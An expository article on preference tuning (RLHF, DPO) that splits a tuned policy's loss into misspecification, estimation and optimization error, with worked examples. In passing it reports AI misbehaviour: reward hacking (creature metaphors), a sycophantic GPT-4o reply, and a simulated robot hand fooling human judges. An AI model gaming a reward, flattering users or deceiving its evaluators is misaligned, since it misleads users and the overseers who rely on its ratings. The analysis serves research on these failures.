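# When preference tuning goes wrong: telling apart optimization, estimation and misspecification error

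## How preference tuning works and where errors enter

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use preference tuning for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as tact or the right amount of caution, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. It is one of several training stages in a current model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it between instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

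Preference tuning can produce models that score well in ways nobody wanted, flatter their users, or give nearly the same answer every time. These failures are well known, but their causes are much less clear. The labels, or the models fitted to them, may misrepresent what people want. There may be too few comparisons. Or the problem may be how training optimizes the score.

### From comparisons to a reward model

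*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The human judge preferred GPT-4's answer.

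A single comparison records only which response the judge preferred, not whether the judge cared about the correct name, the full sentence or the polite warning at the end. A model trained on many such comparisons has to infer from the pattern across them which of these features people like.

To turn comparisons into something trainable, RLHF assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches:

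P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these chances. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons therefore can't determine a score's absolute level.

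The reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, by maximizing the average of log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)) over the dataset. If only the last layer is trainable, this is ordinary logistic regression. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features that the language model computes for each answer (4,096 in Llama 7B), and training finds the weights.

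The result is a proxy reward. Nobody observes the true reward, which is the score an answer would get if we could perfectly measure what we want.

### From a reward model to a policy

The next step trains the language model, now called the policy and written π, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Training for the score alone tends to go badly, because the policy can drift towards strange text on which the reward model's estimates are worthless. So the standard objective includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref:

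maximize: expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The weight β sets how strongly the penalty counts against the reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

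This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove the formula, we call the right-hand side π_opt. Substituting it into the objective and rearranging gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π_opt.

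The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B's reward is higher by 1. The optimal policy gives B about 23% of the time with β = 1, and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. When β is small, a small difference in reward can therefore make the policy choose one answer almost every time, whether the difference is real or an error in the reward model. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that optimization can amplify a modest error in the estimated reward into a large loss in the policy.

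Computing the solution directly is infeasible for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. RLHF instead approximates it by trial and error. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, using small steps to keep training stable.

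Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the exact solution to avoid the reward model altogether. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

so every policy implies a reward for which it would be optimal. The troublesome Z(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the reference policy and the comparisons:

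loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Minimizing it raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy. There is no separate reward model and the policy need not generate anything during training. DPO still has a proxy reward, though. It sits inside the policy, and whatever is wrong with the comparisons goes straight into the model that users will talk to.

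Best-of-N sampling is an alternative that trains no policy. The reference policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Raising N optimizes harder against the reward model, much as lowering β does. WebGPT (2021) and Llama 2 (2023) are among the systems that used this method, according to lecture slides from McGill University. It is also useful to researchers because there is no policy training run that could go wrong, so a bad result points towards the reward model.

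### Three failures

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in deployed models, which began to bring goblins and gremlins into metaphors with GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. Two-thirds of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, although that setting accounted for only 2.5% of all responses. The reward meant to encourage the personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, partly because model outputs were reused in later training data. OpenAI did not say whether this reward came from human comparisons, or whether more data would have corrected it, so the cause of the failure is only partly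 known.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025, a user told a newly updated GPT-4o that they felt like "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied that this was incredibly powerful. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Lambert's textbook chapter on these failures, *Over Optimization*, gives the exchange as an example of agreement that preference data can reinforce when it rewards support and confidence over accuracy.

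Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's outputs. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each. The base model, which had no instruction or preference tuning, spread its answers fairly evenly. Meta's own tuned version gave "7" most of the time, and the answers of a version trained with DPO were also strongly skewed towards it. However, "7" was already the base model's most common answer, and instruction tuning alone had shifted answers in the same direction, though less far. Preference tuning therefore seems to have enlarged an existing bias.

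### Where the three-way split comes from

The idea of sorting a learning system's shortfall into three errors is older than RLHF. It comes from supervised learning, where a program learns to predict known answers from examples. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, wanted to know how carefully one should solve the optimization problem inside a learning algorithm when computing time is short. They compared four predictors:

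- f_best, the best predictor possible;
- f_class, the best one within the family of functions that the system can express;
- f_sample, the member of that family that fits the training examples best;
- f_found, the one the algorithm had reached when it stopped.

Write R(f) for the expected loss of a predictor on new data. The total shortfall, R(f_found) − R(f_best), then splits into steps, each averaged over the random draw of training examples:

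E = E_app + E_est + E_opt

E_app = R(f_class) − R(f_best)
E_est = R(f_sample) − R(f_class)
E_opt = R(f_found) − R(f_sample)

Approximation error, E_app, occurs when the model family is too narrow to contain the right answer. Estimation error, E_est, comes from training on only a sample. Optimization error, E_opt, occurs when training stops before reaching the best fit. A richer family lowers approximation error but usually raises estimation error, and more examples lower estimation error.

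Their surprising result concerned the last term, E_opt. When computing time is the bottleneck, optimizing less carefully can produce a better model, because the time saved goes into processing more examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the crudest optimizer in their comparison, was among the best learners. E_opt can also be negative, because f_sample fits the training examples best but does not necessarily have the lowest loss on new data. An algorithm that stops early can therefore do better on new data than f_sample.

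John Schulman, then at OpenAI, applied this way of thinking to RLHF in a 2023 invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The abstract describes RLHF as "a chain of approximations", each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get. Nathan Lambert, who was in the audience, wrote in Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF* that the talk was not very technical and focused mainly on the proxy, a score that at best correlates with a chatbot's usefulness but is used as the goal in training.

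Lambert's textbook later listed several sources of error: approximation error, because a reward model cannot fit preferences perfectly; estimation error, because the reward model overfits its training data; and optimization error in training the policy. The list is not exhaustive, and Lambert calls it an open research question which of these errors cause the failures.

The supervised-learning account of error does not fully apply to RLHF. Bottou and Bousquet treat the data as defining what is correct, so their formula has no term for flawed labels, and RLHF needs one. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) instead sort the method's problems by stage (human feedback, reward model, policy), and many of the hardest are in the feedback. They describe an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot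 hand from flat video images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it were grasping, and the judges could not tell that it wasn't. More judgements from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the mistake.

Theorists have also divided the shortfall in different ways. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) stays close to the original three terms, while *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) uses concentration, optimization and generalization error. The same word can therefore refer to different quantities in different papers. A breakdown made for preference tuning also needs a separate term for the preference labels.

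### Overfitting, over-optimization and optimization error

Overfitting, over-optimization and optimization error have similar names but different meanings, and the literature does not always distinguish them. Overfitting means that a reward model predicts the comparisons it was trained on better than new ones from the same task. Over-optimization, in Schulman's usage, means that as the proxy reward rises during training, the true reward first improves and then gets worse. Optimization error is the difference in true value between the exact optimum of the chosen objective and the policy that training produced.

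Two meanings of "optimization error" are easy to mix up. In the course slides *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert uses it to mean training the policy too hard against the reward model. Bottou and Bousquet used it to mean nearly the opposite, a failure to reach the optimum.

A small invented example shows that over-optimization needs no optimization error at all. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives a plain answer 50% of the time, a better one 49.9%, and a flattering falsehood 0.1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −3. The reward model gets the first two right but scores the falsehood at +3. The exact solution then gives the following policies:

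| Penalty weight β | Share of flattering falsehoods | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy, no training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 85.4% | 2.71 | −2.42 |

The proxy reward rises with every row, while the true reward peaks and then collapses. Each row shows the exact optimum for its β, so the optimization error is zero throughout. Suppose a developer chooses β = 0.25 but training stalls early, at the policy in the row for β = 1. That run has a large optimization error, but its policy has a higher true reward than the optimum for β = 0.25.

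Overfitting in the usual sense would also be hard to detect here. If the comparisons use pairs of answers drawn from the reference policy, only about two pairs in a thousand include the falsehood, so a reward model can give it a badly wrong score with almost no effect on measured accuracy. The error starts to matter once tuning pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers.

Lambert concludes that over-optimization is a problem with the metric, not with generalization. That seems too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with the same slides, which list estimation error among the causes. The slides also show an experiment in which Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and tuned a policy against one of them. Beyond a certain point, the policy's gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. Both models had learned from the same kind of labels,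 so a bias shared by all the labels cannot explain the gap between them, and limited data is the more likely explanation.

In the invented example, the +3 could have come from either source. Perhaps the judges like flattery and would have preferred the falsehood however often they saw it. Or perhaps they would have rejected it, but it came up so rarely that the reward model's score for it was poorly estimated. The table would be the same in both cases. Collecting many more comparisons that include the falsehood would show which explanation is right, because more data would correct a poor estimate but wouldn't change the judges' taste for flattery.

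## Splitting the loss into three terms

To measure how much of a loss comes from biased judges and how much from too few comparisons, we have to consider what the policy would have been without each problem. We can adapt Bottou and Bousquet's chain of predictors for this if we start it from what people want instead of from the data.

### Four policies

The chain needs a common scale. Take the training objective and put the true reward in place of the proxy:

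V(π) = expected true reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Theoretical work often uses this scale. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), for example, judges a policy built on a fitted reward by how far its V falls below that of the best policy for the true reward. Four policies matter:

- π_true, the exact optimum for the true reward;
- π_labels, the exact optimum for the reward that the reward model would learn from unlimited comparisons, made by the same judges on the same mix of answers;
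- π_fit, the exact optimum for the reward fitted to the n comparisons that the developer has;
- π_trained, the policy that training produced.

For DPO, π_labels and π_fit are the policies that minimize the DPO loss on unlimited comparisons and on the n available ones. The total loss is V(π_true) − V(π_trained), and it is the sum of three differences:

misspecification = V(π_true) − V(π_labels)
estimation = V(π_labels) − V(π_fit)
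optimization = V(π_fit) − V(π_trained)

The intermediate values cancel, so the sum is exact for any models and data. In practice, though, a developer has only π_trained and can't compute V even for that policy, because V depends on the true reward.

### Which terms can be negative

The proof of the exact solution in the previous section rewrote the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence from the optimum. With the true reward in the objective, this becomes

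V(π_true) − V(π) = β × KL(π, π_true)

for every policy π. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity for a single prompt. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states it for sequences of decisions, where the divergences at successive steps add up. The three terms are therefore

misspecification = β × KL(π_labels, π_true)
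estimation = β × [KL(π_fit, π_true) − KL(π_labels, π_true)]
optimization = β × [KL(π_trained, π_true) − KL(π_fit, π_true)]

KL divergence is never negative, so neither is the misspecification term. The other two terms are differences between divergences and can have either sign. The estimation term can be negative if a small sample happens to understate a bias that more data would have revealed. The optimization term can be negative if training stops before it has fully exploited a bad reward. But if the fitted reward is correct, π_fit equals π_true and stopping early can only lose value.

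These signs depend on counting the KL penalty as part of the value. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that an algorithm can do well on the penalized objective without being optimal on plain reward. Suppose a prompt has three answers that the reference policy gives equally often, with true rewards 1, 0 and 0, and β = 1. The exact optimum gives the good answer 58% of the time. A reward model that scored this answer 3 instead of 1 would raise that to 91%. This misspecification looks like an improvement on plain reward, because average true reward rises from 0.58 to 0.91, but V falls from 0.453 to 0.177.

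Which scale is right depends on what the penalty is for. If it only guards against errors in the proxy, it doesn't belong in a measure that uses the true reward. One reason to keep it is that variety is a property of a whole policy, so a score for single answers can't include it. The penalty counts at least some of what a policy loses when it gives the same answer every time.

### Label and model misspecification

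Misspecification has two sources that need different remedies. We can separate them by adding a fifth policy, π_judges, which is the exact optimum for a score that reproduces the judges' real choice frequencies, with no limit on what the networks can express. Label misspecification is V(π_true) − V(π_judges), which is never negative for the same reason as before. Model misspecification is V(π_judges) − V(π_labels), which can be negative if a crude model happens to miss a bias in the labels.

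Labels can mislead even when judges are careful and consistent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies judges who rate an action by what they believe the agent will do next. In its noiseless case, one mistaken belief about an action is enough to switch the trained policy to that action.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes errors in the preference model (usually Bradley-Terry), in the reward model, and in the reference policy that DPO uses to express its reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that the reward model can be misspecified even when the Bradley-Terry formula is correct.

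The Bradley-Terry formula can fail even when no judge has a bad preference and the ranking is right. In an invented example, half of the judges score answers X, Y and Z at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half can't tell them apart and guess. X then beats Y in 69% of comparisons, and Y beats Z in 69%. Bradley-Terry scores that fit both figures predict that X beats Z 83% of the time, but the real figure is 74%, so no single set of scores fits all three frequencies.

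When no score reproduces the judges' choices, π_judges doesn't exist, and the line between label and model misspecification becomes a matter of convention. The result of "unlimited comparisons" also depends on which pairs the judges see, so the definition of π_labels has to fix the mix of answers. For example, a dataset with only X–Y and Y–Z pairs leads to a score gap of about 1.6 between X and Z, while one with only X–Z pairs leads to a gap of about 1.05. In the extreme case, an answer never appears in any pair, and its score stays undetermined however many comparisons the judges make. One could reasonably classify the resulting error as either misspecification or estimation error.

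Defining the true reward first requires deciding whose preferences it represents. Liu and colleagues list these possible targets: an average over people, a subgroup's preferences, each individual's preferences, and a robust compromise. A label that is biased relative to one target may be correct for another.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers. One is correct, and another is wrong but agrees with the user. The third is also wrong, and the judges have rarely compared it with anything. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, and β = 1. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.

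The judges like agreement, so unlimited comparisons would give the agreeable answer a score of 1.5. The rarely compared answer won its few comparisons by luck, and the fitted reward model scores it at 2. Training then stops when the logarithm of each answer's weight relative to the reference policy is half what the exact solution requires.

| Policy | Scores (correct, agreeable, rare) | Probabilities | V |
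| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π_true | 1, 0, 0 | 58%, 21%, 21% | 0.453 |
| π_labels | 1, 1.5, 0 | 33%, 55%, 12% | 0.186 |
| π_fit | 1, 1.5, 2 | 19%, 31%, 51% | 0.108 |
| π_trained | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 25%, 33%, 42% | 0.234 |

The second row shows how the values arise. Under π_labels the average true reward is 0.332, the probability of the correct answer. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.146, which leaves 0.186. The total loss of 0.219 splits as follows:

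misspecification = 0.453 − 0.186 = +0.267
estimation = 0.186 − 0.108 = +0.078
optimization = 0.108 − 0.234 = −0.126

All of the misspecification here comes from the labels, because the scores reproduce the judges' choices exactly. The judges' preference for agreement is just strong enough to cancel the benefit of tuning. π_labels gives the correct answer 33.2% of the time, slightly less often than the reference policy.

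*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses this kind of error in general. Gans writes the learned reward as a weighted sum of an answer's true quality and a spurious feature that the preference data reward. The spurious feature multiplies each answer's probability by an extra exponential factor, which grows as β shrinks. If the feature is equally common among good and bad answers, the factor is the same on average at every quality level, and tuning still raises quality, though less than it could. Tuning can lower quality when the feature is more common among bad answers, as agreement is here. Gans also constructs a case in which tuning lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

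The estimation term looks small given that the rare answer's probability rises from 12% to 51%. Average true reward falls by 0.145, but the three answers' probabilities are now closer to equal, so the KL penalty is smaller by 0.067, which offsets almost half of that drop. With a different sample, estimation error could have raised the policy's value. If chance had produced fitted scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, π_fit would have had a value of 0.428 and the estimation term would have been −0.242.

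Comparisons are also less informative when one answer nearly always wins. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* analyzes a DPO variant and separates error due to what the policy can represent from error due to finite data. Its bound on the finite-data error contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one answer beats the other. This factor is 4 when the answers are evenly matched and about 21 when one wins 95% of the time, so nearly one-sided pairs need much more data.

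The optimization term is negative because stopping early limited the damage from a bad reward. With the correct reward, the same half tilt would have lowered the value from 0.453 to 0.422.

### The order of the steps changes the answer

The split above adds the labels' error to the true reward first, then the estimation error, and finally the early stop, but the three can be added in any order. For example, if unbiased judges had made the comparisons but the small sample had still overrated the rare answer in the same way, the scores would be 1, 0 and 2, and the exact optimum would have a value of −0.021. The table gives V for every combination of the three changes.

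| Errors in the reward | Scores | V at the exact optimum | V at half the tilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.453 | 0.422 |
| Labels only | 1, 1.5, 0 | 0.186 | 0.303 |
| Estimation only | 1, 0, 2 | −0.021 | 0.229 |
| Both | 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.108 | 0.234 |

If estimation error is added first, its term is 0.453 − (−0.021) = 0.474 instead of 0.078. The labels' error, added second, then seems to help, because the value rises from −0.021 to 0.108, which makes its term −0.129. The policies and the total do not change.

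The reason is that the two errors partly offset each other. Overrating the agreeable answer draws probability away from the overrated rare answer, which spreads the policy out and shrinks the KL penalty. Separately, the errors cause losses of 0.267 and 0.474, which add up to 0.741, but together they cause a loss of only 0.345. Splitting the loss therefore requires choosing which error gets credit for the difference of 0.397. Leaving the penalty out of V does not remove the problem. Estimation error then lowers average true reward by 0.145 or 0.331, depending on which error is counted first, although the labels' error is harmful in either order.

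For small errors, the loss is approximately the variance of the reward error across answers drawn from π_true, divided by 2β. Liu derives an exact large-sample result of the same form, with a weighted variance. The variance of a sum of two errors includes their covariance, which is all counted under whichever error comes second in the chain. If the estimation error averages to zero over many possible samples, so does its covariance with a fixed label bias. The order then matters much less for an average over many training runs than for explaining why a single model failed, at least while the errors are small.

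Other fields face the same problem. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) covers forecasts for bank stress tests and credit losses, where analysts replace one input at a time to explain why a forecast moved. The contributions add up exactly to the total change in any order, but their sizes depend on the order. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) finds no theoretical reason to prefer one order over another. A common remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each change's contribution over all orders. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) lists as advantages that the shares still add up to the total and that a change that never makes a difference gets a share of zero. However, computing the Shapley value requires evaluating every combination of changes, and the number of combinations doubles with each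 added change.

The three changes can be made in six orders, and the eight values in the table are enough to calculate the terms for every order. Averaged over the six orders, the terms are +0.086 for the labels, +0.226 for estimation and −0.093 for optimization. By this measure estimation is the largest problem, whereas in the original order the labels were.

Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, but the result doesn't show what any particular repair would achieve for a developer who has π_trained, whose value is 0.234. Unbiased labels alone, with the same estimation error and the same early stop, would lower the value to 0.229, even though the labels' bias was the largest term in the original split. Unlimited comparisons from the same biased judges would raise it to 0.303, and finishing the training run would lower it to 0.108. All three repairs together would raise it to 0.453.

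The choice of β causes a further ambiguity. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes how policies with different amounts of tilt are the exact optima for different KL weights. Half the tilt at β = 1 is therefore the exact optimum at β = 2. A developer who chose β = 2 and trained perfectly would release the same model as the one who chose β = 1 and stopped halfway, but with no optimization error. If V keeps its weight of 1, the loss of 0.219 then consists of 0.031 for choosing a stronger penalty, 0.119 for misspecification and 0.069 for estimation. (Real training runs needn't stop exactly on this path, so the match will usually be rough.)

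So a claim such as "estimation error caused most of the loss" is incomplete unless it specifies which labels, objective and training run stayed fixed while the amount of data changed. With the order used in the definitions (labels, then data, then training), estimation error measures how much additional comparisons from the same judges would help if training were exact.

### Two published splits

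Most theoretical papers on RLHF bound the total loss instead of dividing it by cause. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), for instance, bounds the loss by the largest error in the learned score differences. Two papers from early 2026 divide an error into three named parts, but neither set matches the terms defined here.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* asks whether a policy trained on n prompts will do well on new prompts. Write J for the average objective over all prompts, J_S for its average over the n training prompts, and π_S for an optimum on those prompts. The loss is then at most the sum of

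concentration error = |J(π_true) − J_S(π_S)|
optimization error = |J_S(π_S) − J_S(π_trained)|
generalization error = |J_S(π_trained) − J(π_trained)|

The sample here consists of prompts, not comparisons. The analysis takes true rewards as given and assumes that they are a weighted sum of known features, so it leaves out biased labels, the fitting of a reward model, and model misspecification. Under these assumptions, one theorem in the paper shows that with enough sufficiently varied prompts, the optimum on the sample is very likely to be *exactly* the true one. A finite number of noisy comparisons could not guarantee that. According to the paper, applying its guarantees without accounting for model misspecification could lead to underestimating alignment errors.

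In the worked example, which has one prompt, this analysis would cover only the top row of the second table. The entire loss would be the 0.031 that early stopping causes when the reward is correct. The absolute values make the split an upper bound, because errors with opposite effects add up instead of cancelling. The optimization error also uses the training objective, so the benefit of avoiding a bad reward by stopping early can't appear as a negative term.

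Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, drop the assumption of known rewards. They ask how far a policy's measured score may be from its true value. The measured score uses a finite set of prompts, a few sampled answers to each, a learned reward and an approximate KL penalty. Their bound on the difference has three parts:

- sampling error, from the limited number of prompts and answers;
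- reward shift error, the difference between the policy's average learned reward and its average true reward;
- KL clipping error, from cutting off extreme values of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which developers do to keep training stable.

Both quantities in this comparison belong to the same policy, so there is no better policy to compare it with and no optimization error. The sampling error also differs from estimation error as defined here, because it concerns the prompts and answers in the evaluation, not the number of human comparisons.

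Reward shift combines sources of error that the three-term split tries to separate. Tang and colleagues bound it by the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. Biased judges, a reward model that is too simple and a small sample all raise the root-mean-square error. The factor is more useful for diagnosis because the paper splits it into a part due to new prompts and a part due to the policy's new answers.

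The reward shift is useful for judging how far to distrust a reported score, but its size can also mislead readers about how much value the policy has lost. In the worked example, π_trained has an average score of 1.582 under the fitted reward, while its average true reward is 0.254. The shift is 1.328, six times the total loss. Subtracting 1.328 from every fitted score would reduce the shift to zero without changing the policy, because only differences between scores affect tuning.

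Clipping doesn't obviously fit into any of the three terms. As Tang and colleagues point out, the mismatch it creates remains even with unlimited evaluation data, so it resembles misspecification, but neither the labels nor the reward model causes it. If the chosen objective uses the exact KL penalty, the effect of clipping on the policy is part of optimization error. If the developer treats the clipped version as the objective, π_fit already includes that effect, and the same training run has a different optimization error.

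## Proofs that assume unlimited data and perfect training

With unlimited comparisons, π_fit equals π_labels, and with perfect training, π_trained equals π_fit. The estimation and optimization terms are then zero, so any remaining loss is misspecification. Theorists use this idealized setting to find out how badly preference tuning can fail even with unlimited data and computing power.

### When the networks can't express the right answer

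*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares RLHF, DPO and online DPO in this setting. Online DPO draws new pairs of answers during training, often from the current policy, and has judges compare them. The judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true reward, so all of the misspecification comes from the models. The reward class is the set of reward functions that the reward model can express, and the policy class is the set of policies that the language model can express. The measure of success is V, the true reward minus the KL penalty.

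| | Policy class contains the optimum | Policy class is too small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward class contains the truth | All three methods reach the optimum | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| Reward class is too small | DPO does at least as well as RLHF | Either can win; if the classes match, RLHF and DPO tie and online DPO can beat both |

If the reward and policy classes are both large enough, RLHF learns the true reward and then maximizes it. DPO fits a policy to the judges' choice frequencies, and only the optimal policy reproduces them exactly.

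A simple example shows what happens when the policy class is too small. Answers A, B and C have true rewards 12, 12 and 0, the reference policy gives each a third of the time, and β = 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, which must lie between −2 and 2. Its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. The best it can do is favor either A or B as strongly as θ allows. At θ = 2 it gives A 87% of the time and C 12%, which raises V from 8 to 9.9.

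RLHF finds this policy (or its mirror image at θ = −2) because it learns the rewards first and then searches the policy class for the highest V. DPO instead fits the policy to the judges' choices. The judges choose A over B half the time, which favors θ = 0. They almost always choose A over C, which pushes θ up, and B over C, which pushes it down equally. DPO therefore ends at θ = 0, and the policy never changes. Online DPO ends there too, even with PILAF, a way of sampling pairs meant to make the DPO loss track V. PILAF's guarantee is useful only if the policy's implied rewards are close to the true ones, which is impossible here.

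Now suppose that the policy can take any form, but the reward model has to score C exactly halfway between A and B. As before, the comparisons pull the scores in opposite directions, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score. RLHF then has no reward differences to optimize and stays at V = 8. DPO has no separate reward model, so the restriction doesn't affect it, and it reaches the true optimum of 11.6.

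In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had already found that DPO has an advantage when the reward class is too small. They measured plain reward, without the KL penalty. In their bounds, RLHF keeps a constant extra error, while developers can shrink DPO's extra error by tuning β. But tuning β can't work for every policy class. In the example with the single setting θ, DPO stays at the reference policy whatever β is.

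When both classes are too small but match each other, RLHF and DPO fit the same functions to the same data and produce the same policy. Online DPO can do better because it changes the data. If the true rewards in the example are 24, 12 and 0, ordinary DPO stops at θ ≈ 0.76, where V is 15.6, because the comparisons between B and C pull θ down. Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy, which produces B and C less often as θ rises. This weakens the downward pull, and online DPO ends at θ = 2, where V is 20.3.

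If the reward and policy classes don't match, a bad reward model can help. In one of the paper's constructions, A and B are equally good, but the reward model can express only one function, which wrongly ranks A above C and C above B. RLHF reaches V = 0.729 with this reward model, while DPO reaches 0.667. The wrong scores help because they break the tie between A and B, and in this construction it is better to favor one of them than to treat them equally.

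The paper proves strict gaps only for constructed cases like these. It also reports small experiments with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and worse when only the last block and output layer of the reward model were trainable. It also did worse with both restrictions. These results agree with the proofs but don't test them directly, because the runs had finite data and imperfect training.

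Which restriction is more realistic? Reward models are often much smaller than policies (6 billion parameters against 175 billion in one well-known OpenAI system), which would favour DPO. But a reward model only has to judge a finished answer. A DPO policy has to choose each word in light of how good the possible continuations are, and that depends on the reference policy as well as on the reward. The paper argues that a policy therefore needs more capacity than a reward model to avoid misspecification. (Its separate result for limited data also favours RLHF.)

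### How pair counts can reverse a preference

DPO can also make the policy worse. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, 2025) construct a case in which exact DPO on unlimited, honest comparisons makes the best answer less likely.

They first show what DPO computes. Write p_ij for the true chance that answer i beats answer j, q_ij for the chance that the policy's implied rewards give, and n_ij for the number of times the dataset compares the two. DPO chooses the policy that minimizes

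sum over pairs of n_ij × KL(p_ij, q_ij)

where each KL divergence compares two win probabilities. If some policy matches every pair, the sum is zero for that policy and the counts make no difference. If none does, the counts decide which pairs DPO fits well and which it sacrifices.

In their example, A, B and C have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, so B is best. The reference policy is uniform, and the policy again has probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, this time with no limit on θ. Its implied rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. If either A or B scores above C, the other must therefore score equally far below C, although both have higher true rewards than C.

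Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A's true lead over C is 1, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. That gives B an implied reward of about −1, the lowest of the three. The table shows the results for β = 1. Where one pair makes up 98% of the comparisons, the other two make up 1% each.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
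| DPO, 98% A–C pairs | 64% | 10% | 26% | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| DPO, equal counts | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| DPO, 98% A–B pairs | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, 98% B–C pairs | 2% | 85% | 13% | 2.72 | 2.10 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

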